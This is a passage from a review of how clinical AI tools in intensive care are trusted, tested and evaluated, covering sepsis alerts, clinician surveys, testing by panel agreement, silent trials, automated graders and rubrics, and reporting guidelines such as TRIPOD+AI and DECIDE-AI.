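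Clinicians could confirm or dismiss each alert. The median time to the first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter for patients whose alert they confirmed within three hours than for patients whose alert they dismissed, confirmed later or never addressed. The researchers adjusted this result for how patients presented and how ill they were.

Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, so the result doesn't show that the alert saved two hours. Suppose an alert has no effect. It sounds for 100 patients with obvious sepsis, and their doctors confirm it promptly and order antibiotics after one hour, as they would have done anyway. It also sounds for 100 patients whose diagnosis is in doubt. Their doctors leave the alert unconfirmed and order antibiotics after three hours, when test results come back. Comparing the two groups would show a two-hour difference even though the alert made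 no difference to when either group was treated.

The comparison may partly be between clear and disputed cases. Adjusting for severity would not fix this, because equally ill patients can differ greatly in how clear their diagnosis is, as in Rhee and colleagues' survey. Comparing death rates between the same groups would have the same weakness. The most reliable solution is to show the alert for some patients and withhold it for others at random.

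The researchers suggest that clinicians used the system because the alert showed which factors had triggered it. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, makes a similar argument in Scientific American, comparing an unintelligible AI model to a new team member nobody will work with because nobody can understand them. Explanations may well encourage clinicians to use an alert, but in the experiments on wrong advice they did little to help clinicians recognise errors, so explaining an alert well could increase its use without making it safer.

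### Trust that depends on agreement

In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 clinicians about CONCERN, a system already running in their hospitals. CONCERN marks each patient green, yellow or red by their risk of deterioration. It bases the colour mainly on nurses' records, such as what they write in their notes and how often they check vital signs, because nurses document differently when a patient worries them.

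The eight nurses and nine prescribers (eight physicians and a physician assistant) judged the system mainly by whether its colour matched their own impression. Their trust grew when it did and fell when it didn't. One nurse said she would trust the system less if it showed green for a patient she was worried about. None of the clinicians asked for a measure of the system's accuracy.

This fits the theory that clinicians use clear cases as a sample for judging a system. But with CONCERN, agreement is poor evidence of accuracy, because the score is partly a record of the nurses' own concern. A nurse whose view matches the score learns little about whether either is right, though a doctor who has not seen the patient since morning may learn much more from it. Some nurses had also changed how they documented, or said they would, to make the colour match their judgement, which would make the agreement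 even less informative.

Disagreeing with the system did not always reduce clinicians' trust in it. Some treated the colour as one piece of information among many and were not bothered by an occasional error. One nurse had seen patients she thought should have been marked red, but the mismatches weren't frequent enough for her to say "oh, this is garbage." A physician whose patient's colour changed to yellow because of extra paperwork was still glad of the prompt to check.

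None of the participants worked in intensive care, although the system also ran there. They had used it for six months at most, and they knew the interviewer belonged to the team behind it, which may have made them more polite.

How clinicians respond to a disagreement with the AI also seems to depend on the reason for it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, 16 clinicians used a system that displayed the factors behind its predictions. One doctor usually looked at albumin and potassium in her kidney patients. When the system emphasised sodium and a hormone instead, a choice on which competent doctors might differ, she took it as a reason to consult the literature. But the doctor who said that AI can't be trusted when it contradicts clinical common sense was talking about plain mistakes, such as flagging digestive disease in a patient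 whose recorded value for it was zero.

The same study gives a reason to be careful with clinicians' own reports. Their average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale when they used the system. Their accuracy, measured for only eight of them, rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, which could easily be due to chance. The clinicians may therefore have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

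### Checks at the bedside

Intensive care nurses say they deal with doubtful advice by looking at the patient. For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul. The nurses discussed five written scenarios, including one in which an AI gives persuasive but misleading advice.

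One nurse said she would first check the numbers on the monitor, because the system may rely on them and they may be wrong. She would then reassess the patient and decide whether the patient needed what the system recommended. Another nurse pointed out that nurses already question doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow an AI's without question.

The check works because staff can notice things that the software can't detect. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that he can sometimes see that a patient is doing badly when the laboratory results and the monitor don't show it. This check should catch many errors on clear cases. It offers less protection when staff can't judge from the patient's appearance, for example, whether shock is due to infection or heart failure.

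In the focus groups, nurses described what they think they should do, which may differ from what they would do on a busy shift. Of the 38 nurses, 31 rarely used AI for problems in intensive care and 4 never did. Even in Festor and colleagues' simulation, unsafe advice did not make physicians look back at the patient more often.

### Trust by type of patient

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that asked clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta where they would trust AI. Of the 57 who responded, 39 worked in intensive care and 13 in emergency departments.

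| Type of patient | Would trust AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 43 of 57 (75%) |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 27 of 57 (47%) |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 25 of 57 (44%) |
| Undiagnosed, in the emergency department | 25 of 57 (44%) |

The gap between stable patients and the other three groups is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among those three could be. Darla and colleagues attribute the pattern to a belief that decisions about sicker patients need more human judgement. Clinicians may also be less willing to risk a mistake when it is more likely to harm the patient.

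Neither explanation is about accuracy. The low figure for intensive care happens to match the Epic model's weaker performance there, but the figure for emergency patients is equally low even though the model did best in the emergency department. Most respondents (35 of 57) had never used AI in their clinical work, so their answers probably reflect a general attitude rather than experience with a particular tool. Nobody knows how many clinicians saw the invitation, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views.

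The survey grouped patients by how ill they were, not by how much clinicians would agree about them. A smaller part of the study comes closer to addressing agreement. In it, Darla and colleagues took five physicians and advanced practice providers through the treatment of a man with septic shock. The five were sceptical of AI for routine protocol steps, such as the first fluids and the choice of antibiotic in an uncomplicated case, but more open to it for later decisions about further fluids, which vasopressor to use and whether to give steroids.

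If other clinicians feel the same way, they want help mainly with disputed decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues' participants were also most willing to defer to the AI on those decisions. But five people are too few to establish a preference, and Darla and colleagues present the result only as an illustration.

### Why use is a poor measure of trust

Hospitals can count how often staff act on an alert, but staff may act on alerts they don't believe. Beebe could not dismiss the sepsis alert for her leukaemia patient on her own, because hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception. Mitchell estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, and says that his colleagues have trouble trusting them. They still have to assess every alert, which takes them away from patients already known to be at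 high risk. A log of responses would make staff at both hospitals appear to rely on the alerts.

Staff may also ignore a tool they do trust. In the Dutch survey reported in *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, 58 of 64 physicians were willing to consult a prediction before discharging a patient, but only 44 thought they had time to take it into account. They answered before the tool arrived, so even the 44 could only guess whether they would have time. Of the 22 clinicians at Emory who had used AI, 12 named lack of trust as a barrier, 12 named insufficient training, and 7 named disruption to their work.

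Liability can make staff either less or more willing to follow an alert. Several of the Istanbul nurses said they would be blamed if they followed bad advice and a patient came to harm, which gives them a reason not to act on advice even when they think it is probably right. A nurse might also follow an alert she doubts, because ignoring it would be hard to defend if the patient turned out to have sepsis.

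## How to find failures on clear cases before deployment

Once a tool is in use, it is hard to tell how often it fails on clear cases, partly because staff may act on alerts they don't believe. Hospitals and developers can learn more before deployment, most directly by asking several clinicians to judge a set of cases, grouping the cases by how much the clinicians agree, and counting the tool's errors in each group.

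### Testing by level of agreement

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect cases that each pose one specific question, such as whether to start a vasopressor within the next hour. Give the clinicians the same information as the tool.
2. Have several clinicians answer independently, without seeing the tool's output or one another's answers.
3. Group the cases by the share of clinicians who gave the most common answer.
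4. Before running the tool, decide what error rate to tolerate in each group.
5. Run a fixed version of the tool and report its errors by group and by how much harm each could do.

A limited search found no study that had applied all five steps to an intensive care tool, so the full procedure is a synthesis. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output. They ask for limits set in advance, ratings from clinicians who have not seen the judge's score, and separate results for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they disagreed.

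Several studies have used individual steps. In the ChatGPT Health triage test, three physicians judged the cases independently, and the researchers reported clear and edge cases separately. The breast cancer study sorted its questions by how strongly specialists agreed. Before the sepsis simulation at Imperial College London, Nagendran and colleagues tested the six cases on critical care doctors and found 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, set a target in advance of 90% sensitivity for a model that reads kidney ultrasounds. Clinicians chose that target because missed cases would be especially harmful. The search found no study that set separate limits for clear and disputed cases.

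Clinicians should judge the cases before they see the tool's output, because it can sway them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A panel swayed in this way would endorse some of the tool's mistakes, and the results would not count them as mistakes.

On disputed cases, a tool that agrees with a respectable minority of clinicians has not made an obvious mistake, so "error" needs a different definition. One option is to count an answer as wrong only if it falls outside the range of answers the clinicians gave. If they chose blood pressure targets between 60 and 75 mmHg, a suggestion of 70 would pass and 110 would fail.

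### How many clinicians to ask

A small panel will sometimes agree by luck. If a share p of all clinicians would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the chance that n randomly chosen clinicians all give the same answer is:

chance of unanimity = pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

Three clinicians who are only guessing (p = 0.5) will therefore agree 25% of the time, and five will agree 6.25% of the time. Many disputed cases are less evenly split than that, which makes chance agreement more likely:

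| Share of all clinicians who would give the most common answer | All of 3 agree | All of 5 agree | At least 9 of 10 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 70% | 37% | 17% | 15% |
| 80% | 52% | 33% | 38% |
| 97% | 91% | 86% | 97% |

Requiring a larger panel to be unanimous would exclude many clear cases, because each added clinician makes it more likely that someone misreads a chart. A panel of ten with one dissent allowed would keep nearly all of the clearest cases and exclude most of the evenly split ones, but it would still accept 38% of cases on which a fifth of clinicians disagree with the rest.

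Disputed cases mislabeled as clear can make a good tool look bad. Suppose a test has 800 clear cases and 200 on which clinicians are evenly split, and the tool errs on 1% of the clear ones. A panel of three will agree by chance on about 50 of the 200 and wrongly label them clear. The tool's answer will differ from the panel's on about 25 of those 50. The tool will then appear to make 33 errors on 850 clear cases, a rate of 3.9% instead of 1%. With a panel of five, the apparent rate would be about 1.8%.

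A second panel can correct much of this by judging the apparent failures again, mixed with a random sample of cases the tool appeared to get right, without knowing which are which. If the panel reviewed only the apparent failures, it could rule some of them out but couldn't find failures that the first panel missed.

### How many cases to test

Suppose that a tool makes no errors on 300 clear cases. Its true error rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which 300 correct answers in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

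(1 − error rate)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so the error rate is about 1%

If a test finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. For 30 clear cases, that is about 10%, which would be alarming if the errors were dangerous. For 300 cases, it is about 1%, but a single error would raise it to about 1.6%. A developer would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

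The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. ChatGPT Health missed none of the textbook emergencies in 128 responses, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 2.3% if the cases were unrelated. But the responses cover only four conditions, and succeeding on all four is compatible with failing on up to 53% of conditions. Repeating a condition with a different age or sex adds much less information than testing a new one.

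A strict limit will also reject some good tools. A tool that errs on 0.5% of clear cases has only a 22% chance of handling 300 clear cases without an error. Developers need either a larger test or a limit that allows a few errors. They should choose before they see the results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a limit that the tool has already met.

### Finding enough critical cases

A random sample of patients may contain very few of the cases that matter most. If 2% of records show a patient who plainly needs a vasopressor at once, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten. A tool could get all ten right and still fail on up to 26% of such patients. Finding 300 of them by random sampling would require about 15,000 records, and several clinicians would have to judge each one.

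Researchers can use enrichment, which means deliberately adding more of the important cases, so that the panel reviews enough of them. For example, they can search records for very low blood pressure and send those cases to the panel. For combinations too rare to find, they can create synthetic critical cases, as Pias and colleagues did. They can also use trajectory inspection to look for odd advice, although this finds faults without showing how common they are.

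The results from an enriched sample do not show how often a tool will fail in practice unless researchers reweight them to match the mix of cases there. Suppose a sample contains 300 critical cases and 700 routine ones, and the tool errs on 10% of the critical cases and 2% of the routine ones. It makes 44 errors in 1,000 cases, or 4.4%. On a ward where only 2% of cases are critical, its error rate would be about 2.2% (0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 2%). That lower figure is correct, but it hides the tool's failure on one in ten critical patients, so the report should also give the error rate for each group.

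Enrichment can find only the failures that researchers think to look for. A search for low blood pressure will miss a patient whose danger shows only in a blood test. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore ask for a random sample as well as enriched high-risk samples, with separate results for each.

### Checking the AI Clinician for dangerous doses

Such tests are possible even in sepsis, where the right dose is disputed, if they look only for plainly dangerous doses. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician this way in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team, which included some of the system's creators, followed a safety method for machine learning developed at the University of York.

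According to University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a blog post by two of the researchers, a safety specialist on the team noticed that the AI Clinician had no fixed rules to stop it from making obviously dangerous decisions. The post compares these decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. The clinicians on the team then defined four hazards, covering extreme underdosing and overdosing of the two treatments. The team checked them against 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III:

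| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | Data points with that condition | Clinicians took the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid (up to 20 mL/hour) | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Low arterial pressure and low central venous pressure (a rough sign of too little fluid) | 661 | 53.8% |
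| Maximum fluid (over 240 mL/hour) | Arterial pressure of at least 75 mmHg, over 10 litres of excess fluid, and high central venous pressure | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The third condition shows why enrichment matters. A random sample of 10,000 data points would contain about seven examples of it.

Overall, clinicians made one of the unsafe decisions at 21,489 data points (2.2%), and the AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 (2.0%). Because no exact blood pressure separates safe from dangerous levels, the team repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs. The AI Clinician did better than the clinicians on three of the hazards, and the difference on the third hazard in the table could have been due to chance.

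The original system learned only from whether patients survived. The team then retrained it with an added 30-point penalty whenever a decision in the training records matched one of the hazards. The retrained version recommended unsafe decisions at 18,929 data points, 12% fewer than the clinicians but only about 6% fewer than the original version.

A penalty might leave so many dangerous recommendations in place because an unsafe dose can still score higher than any safe one after the penalty is subtracted. If the system values an unsafe dose at 60 points, a penalty of 30 lowers it to 30. The system would then prefer a safe dose worth 50, but it would still recommend the unsafe dose if the best safe one were worth only 20. A fixed rule would block every such recommendation, but it would also block justified exceptions. Some patients with bleeding around the brain, for example, need vasopressors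 to keep their blood pressure unusually high.

Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalties made the system safer with little loss of performance, since its estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. These off-policy estimates are hard to believe. If survival still scored 100 and death −100, as in the original system, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, and 0 would mean that about half of the clinicians' patients did. The counts of unsafe recommendations are better evidence because they do not depend on guessing what would have happened to the patients.

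The clinicians' decisions raise doubts about whether all four hazards are clear cases. In more than half of the data points with very low blood pressure, they gave no vasopressor and hardly any fluid. They did this more often for patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, so they may have been tolerating low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. The data may also include some dying patients, although the team tried to exclude them. A panel that independently judged a sample of these records could have shown which patients nearly every doctor would have treated.

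### Silent trials

Tests on stored records can miss faults that appear only when a tool runs on live data. In a silent trial, the tool makes predictions for current patients, but the staff treating them do not see its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* lists several uses for such trials, including choosing alert thresholds and checking that the tool fits into the hospital's routine.

Kwong and colleagues' model predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back records but 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial at a Toronto children's hospital. In the trial, the model flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although 387 were not.

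The team suspected that the new patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney or the image format might be responsible. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. The image format mattered most. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC reached 0.91. The fault would have produced a false alarm for every swollen kidney that did not need surgery, and nobody could have found it by studying the original records more closely.

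*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a smaller drop in performance for software that looks for harmful immune reactions in clinical notes. Over three months of silent use in 2025, the software performed worse on 884 new notes than it had on past records. Its developers attributed the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

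A silent trial also shows how many alerts staff would receive, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out. Because nobody acts on the output, researchers can compare the time of an alert with the time the problem was recognised, without wondering whether the alert prompted staff to notice it.

Researchers would have to add a panel of doctors to find errors on clear cases. The treating doctor's decision is only one opinion, so if the tool disagrees with it, either could be wrong. A hospital could ask several off-duty doctors to judge a sample of patients each day, before the patients' outcomes are known.

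The planned silent trial of the AI Clinician had some of these features. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a study in four intensive care units, with ICU doctors as evaluators. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* says researchers would compare the system's recommendations with the decisions of duty clinicians who could not see those recommendations. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah says off-duty ICU clinicians reviewed the patient data in batches. A limited search found no published results.

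Silent trials cannot show whether a tool helps patients or how staff will react to its mistakes. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) says that measuring a tool's benefits and the unnecessary reviews it causes requires a separate comparison. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes one such comparison. Some clinicians at the healthcare provider Penda saw alerts from a language model, while the same model ran silently for the others, so researchers could compare what the two groups did in situations that triggered the same alerts.

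Hospitals also run silent trials in different ways, with no agreed standard, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and monitor clinical AI. A hospital that says its tool has passed a silent trial may therefore have checked only that the software runs.

### Automated graders and rubrics

Panels of clinicians are expensive, and language models produce far more text than doctors can read, so developers often use another model to grade the answers. This can hide the errors that a test is supposed to find. In an invented example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, two graders each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes, but one of them misses all five unsafe notes.

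In their second example, a grader reviews 100 notes, misses five unsafe ones and wrongly flags five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians on 90. Its sensitivity is 90% if 50 of the notes are unsafe, because it has caught 45 of them, but zero if only five are unsafe. Serious errors on clear cases should be rare in any tool worth testing, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that a grader can detect them. If a tool made five such errors in 300 cases and the grader missed them all, the developer would count no errors and report an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, although the tool had failed in 1.7% of cases.

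Real graders have blind spots like this. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine in which AI judges graded answers pass or fail. The judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study, judges were good at detecting added or altered facts in a clinical note but hardly better than chance at detecting missing ones. Small changes to a grader can also alter its results. In an audit of software that writes clinical notes, rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

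The problem gets worse if developers use the grader's scores to improve the tool, because they will keep the versions whose mistakes the grader misses. To catch these mistakes, clinicians need to review the answers the grader flagged and a random sample of those it passed.

Many medical tests give the grader a rubric, a list of what a good answer should or should not contain. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether grading with rubrics catches serious mistakes. They had one language model answer questions from three medical test sets and another insert one error into each answer, then scored both versions with the same rubric. The errors were of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed emergency or an invented study. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the pairs from HealthBench, one of the test sets. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged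 that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

On all three test sets, the original and altered answers most often tied. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no meaningful difference to the score. The rubrics did best on HealthBench, with an AUROC of 0.599. The AUROC here is the chance that the original answer scores higher than the altered one, with a tie counting as half, so the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost.

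Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics were among the worst at detecting wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, although the reviewers all agreed that such errors could change a patient's care. The rubrics were therefore missing errors that doctors would find obvious. They were better at detecting missed emergencies and wrong treatments because rubric writers tend to anticipate those, whereas hardly anyone writes a criterion for every wrong dose a model might give.

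Adding criteria for known types of error raised the grader's detection to 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but the grader also flagged some real studies as invented. Farrow and colleagues also looked up each claim in outside sources for 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors but also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were correct. These figures show that a dangerous answer can get a good rubric score, but not how many real errors rubrics miss, because inserted errors may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own.

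### When clinicians agree and are wrong

Testing by agreement can mislead because clinicians can agree and still be wrong. In two of five cases, most of the Montreal intensivists wrongly predicted whether the patient would survive. A tool that predicted those two outcomes correctly would have failed a test based on their opinion. Festor and colleagues, who ran the sepsis simulation, note that systems like the AI Clinician are meant to improve on current practice, so some of their best advice will look strange to doctors. Staff then have to tell a new and better idea from a harmful mistake, often without an explanation.

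When a tool and a panel disagree about a forecast, patient outcomes can show which was right. Suppose a panel unanimously considers 100 patients to be at low risk, but a tool flags them all. If 30 deteriorate in the next day, the panel was wrong about the group, and if only one does, the tool was wrong. A single patient's outcome is weak evidence, because unlikely outcomes sometimes occur. A silent trial is a good setting for this comparison because the tool's warnings cannot change treatment.

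Outcomes are much less useful for judging treatment, because clinicians tend to treat clear cases the same way, which leaves few differently treated patients to compare. The hazard analysis of the AI Clinician had a similar problem. Clinicians often left very low blood pressure untreated, and the AI Clinician recommended withholding treatment less often. The clinicians may have been making a common mistake, or they may have known something that was not in the data. The team did not compare the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions because it had no reliable way to do so.

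A guideline can expose a mistaken consensus if it draws on trials that the panel has forgotten or never read. When the tool's answer matches the guideline but not the panel's answer, researchers should ask the panel for its reasons before counting an error. The panel sometimes has a good reason, as when Lu and colleagues' reviewers objected to mask ventilation for patients who were vomiting blood. A guideline also partly reflects what experts believe, so it may repeat the panel's mistake.

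Researchers can also ask senior doctors to review a patient's whole stay in hindsight, as in the RealICU labels. The doctors should first record an answer using only what was known at the time, so that hindsight doesn't make every error look avoidable. If they change their answer after seeing a scan from the third day, the original consensus was wrong but reasonable. A tool that reached the correct diagnosis on the first day should get credit, though only a pattern over many patients would rule out luck. Hindsight is less useful for judging treatment, because the reviewers see only what happened under the treatment the patient received.

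When all the doctors favour one treatment and the tool recommends another, these checks may not show which treatment is right. A randomised trial could, but doctors will rarely agree to withhold a treatment they all believe a patient needs. Until there is evidence from a trial, the safest course for developers is to count the tool's advice as an error and record the disagreement, so that researchers can return to it if the consensus weakens.

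## How researchers and hospitals judge reliability

Clinical AI usually reaches patients without a test that groups cases by how much clinicians agree. Researchers test a model on past records, and may then try it with a few clinicians and run a randomised trial. Hospitals decide whether to install it and how to monitor it. Any of these stages could reveal a failure on clear cases, but the usual measurements are poor at detecting one.

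| Stage | What people usually measure | Would a failure on clear cases show? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Accuracy on patients from the original dataset | Rarely, because the average hides it |
| External validation | Accuracy on new patients | Only if the new patients or records differ in a way that exposes it |
| Early clinical evaluation | Safety, errors and how clinicians use the advice | Probably, if the failure is common |
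| Randomised trial | Average results with and without the tool | Only if researchers analyse the tool's errors separately |
| Local approval and monitoring | Accuracy at one hospital over time | Only if staff report it or someone reviews clear cases |

### Validation on past records

Testing a model on held-back records is one form of internal validation. Another is cross-validation, which divides the records into, say, ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. External validation tests the model on patients outside the dataset used to develop it, often from other hospitals.

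A model can fail on clear cases with little effect on its AUROC. In a hypothetical test set of 900 survivors and 100 patients who died, a model has an AUROC of 0.90 for 98 of the deaths but gives the other two patients, who were plainly dying, lower risk scores than every survivor. Its overall AUROC is 0.88 (0.98 × 0.90). The 95% confidence interval for a test of this size extends about 0.04 in either direction, so the drop of 0.02 would not stand out.

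External validation is better at finding faults that depend on local patients, equipment or record-keeping. It is much less likely to find a fault like the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, because other hospitals probably treat pneumonia patients with asthma the same way.

Some researchers also report net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones:

net benefit = correct alarms / patients − (false alarms / patients) × t / (1 − t)

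Here t is the risk at which a doctor would act. If t is 20%, a false alarm subtracts a quarter as much as a correct alarm adds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and a tool raises 80 correct alarms and 120 false ones. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.25, or 0.05. The net benefit would be the same whether the 20 patients it missed had puzzling symptoms or obvious ones.

### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI cover

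The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. It has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems, and does not prescribe how to build or test a model. None of the subitems calls for results broken down by case difficulty or by how much raters agreed.

Item 23a comes closest to covering performance on clear cases. It covers performance estimates "including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)". Researchers could treat clear cases as a key subgroup, but the example suggests groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. Item 8b applies when deciding whether a patient had the outcome requires judgement. Researchers should then describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics, but the item does not mention how often the assessors agreed.

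Item 6c, which covers the treatments patients received, may be more useful for finding failures on clear cases. A reader who learns that nearly all the asthma patients went to intensive care could work out why their recorded risk was low.

TRIPOD+AI is for people writing up a study, while *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge how far to believe one. It has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. These don't mention case difficulty or agreement either. The closest is question 4.7, which covers whether researchers evaluated performance appropriately, "for example, calibration, discrimination, and net benefit". AUROC measures discrimination. A model can do well on all three measures and still fail on a few clear cases.

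Two of the questions could even count against a test designed to find such failures:

- Question 1.3 is about whether the dataset is representative. A sample with extra critical cases isn't, unless the researchers reweight the results.
- Question 3.3 is about whether assessors judged the outcome without knowing the data that the model uses. A panel deciding whether a patient needs a vasopressor has to see the blood pressure, which the model probably uses too.

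Question 3.3 makes sense for an outcome such as a later diagnosis of sepsis, because assessors who know a patient's risk factors may find what they expect. It fits less well when a study aims to learn what clinicians would decide from the same information. A careful reviewer could then mark it "not applicable", but someone applying it mechanically might answer "no". That answer would matter under the rule in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026), a review that used PROBAST+AI, whose reviewers rated a whole domain, such as outcome or analysis, at high risk of bias if any answer was "no" or "probably no".

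### Early use with clinicians

Early clinical evaluation is the first stage at which clinicians see a tool's advice while treating real patients. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is the main reporting guideline for this stage. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers who follow it explain how they defined and identified significant errors, and report how often the errors occurred, what seemed to cause them and whether anyone could correct them.

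DECIDE-AI also requires researchers to report how far users agreed with the system and why they departed from its advice. Of all the requirements in these guidelines, this is the most promising for finding failures on clear cases. If several doctors reject an alert because "the patient is obviously well", the researchers have found such a failure. However, DECIDE-AI does not require researchers to sort cases by agreement, and it covers subgroup results only for groups chosen in advance.

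The DECIDE-AI checklist does not include trust. Its expert group discussed how users' trust changes with experience, but left it out because there was no generally accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. A study can therefore follow the whole guideline without recording whether an obvious error made doctors trust the tool less.

Early studies are also small. If a tool errs on 1% of clear cases, it has a 60% chance of making no errors in a study that includes 50 such cases.

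Some fields have very few studies of tools close to clinical use. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025), a review that used DECIDE-AI to appraise studies, found six eligible studies among 5,987 citations.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether a tool helps patients on average. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, the standard for reporting such trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026), CONSORT-AI covers the skills users need, how they interact with the AI, and the analysis of error cases.

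A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers the protocol that researchers write before a trial starts. The Publication Plan (2021), a news site about medical publishing, lists "plans to identify and analyse performance errors" among the guideline's recommended items. Researchers could use that analysis to separate errors on clear cases from errors on disputed ones, but the recommendation doesn't require it.

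A trial registered as NCT07293078 is due to test a language model's advice at admission to intensive care. According to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah (2025), the researchers plan to enrol 1,000 adults, starting at two American community hospitals, MetroWest Medical Center and St. Vincent Hospital. Half will receive usual care, and for the other half the admitting team will also see ChatGPT-5's main diagnosis, ranked alternatives and treatment recommendations.

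The trial had not begun recruiting when the researchers last updated the entry, in December 2025. They planned to start in January 2026 and to finish collecting the main outcome at the end of 2028, when the model will be more than three years old.

The main outcome is the share of patients with at least one clinically important error in diagnosis or treatment during their first seven days in intensive care, or until they leave if sooner. Such errors include missing a critical diagnosis and giving treatment that seriously departs from guidelines and could cause harm. Reviewers will look for these errors in patients' charts without knowing which group each patient was in. The researchers will also compare deaths within 90 days, length of stay and days without a ventilator.

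The main outcome is more relevant to clear cases than mortality is, because many of the errors it counts would be obvious to any intensive care doctor. But it counts errors in the patient's care, not in ChatGPT's advice. If ChatGPT recommends no treatment for a patient in obvious shock and the team ignores that advice, the main outcome is unaffected.

The outcome could also hide harm that the advice causes. Suppose 100 of the 500 patients in usual care have an error. In the other group, the advice prevents errors in 30 patients who would have had one and causes errors in five who would not have. The total falls from 100 to 75, which would probably count as a success. The researchers would not know about the five patients unless they compared each error with the advice the team had received.

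A loss of trust would be just as hard to detect. If doctors stopped reading the advice after an early blunder, the trial's two groups would receive more and more similar care. The trial might then find no benefit, and its main result would not show whether the advice was useless or merely ignored.

The researchers may also generate advice for the patients in usual care without showing it to staff, much like a silent trial within the main one. They could then use an independent panel to test the advice by level of agreement in both groups, but the registry entry does not mention such a plan.

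### The IMPACT framework for language models

TRIPOD+AI was designed mainly for models that don't generate text, so it is of limited help to hospitals judging a chatbot's advice. In May 2026, Yeh, Shih and colleagues published a scoring framework for that purpose in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*. They cite evidence that language models score 84–90% on American medical licensing examinations but only 45–69% on assessments based on medical practice, and argue that the usual automated measures of text miss errors in clinical reasoning.

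Their panel had 58 members from 12 countries and regions, including 36 from Taiwan, where the project began. It included 34 intensivists, along with nurses, pharmacists, computer scientists and engineers, but no patients. A smaller group had drafted the framework from existing tools for judging health information, and panel members commented on it before the vote.

In December 2025, 42 of them voted in a single round. They rated each item as necessary, useful but not necessary, or not necessary, and rated its relevance separately. To stay in the framework, an item needed at least 30 of the 42 to call it necessary, and at least 80% to call it relevant. Yeh and colleagues expressed the first result as a content validity ratio:

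ratio = (votes for "necessary" − half of all votes) / half of all votes

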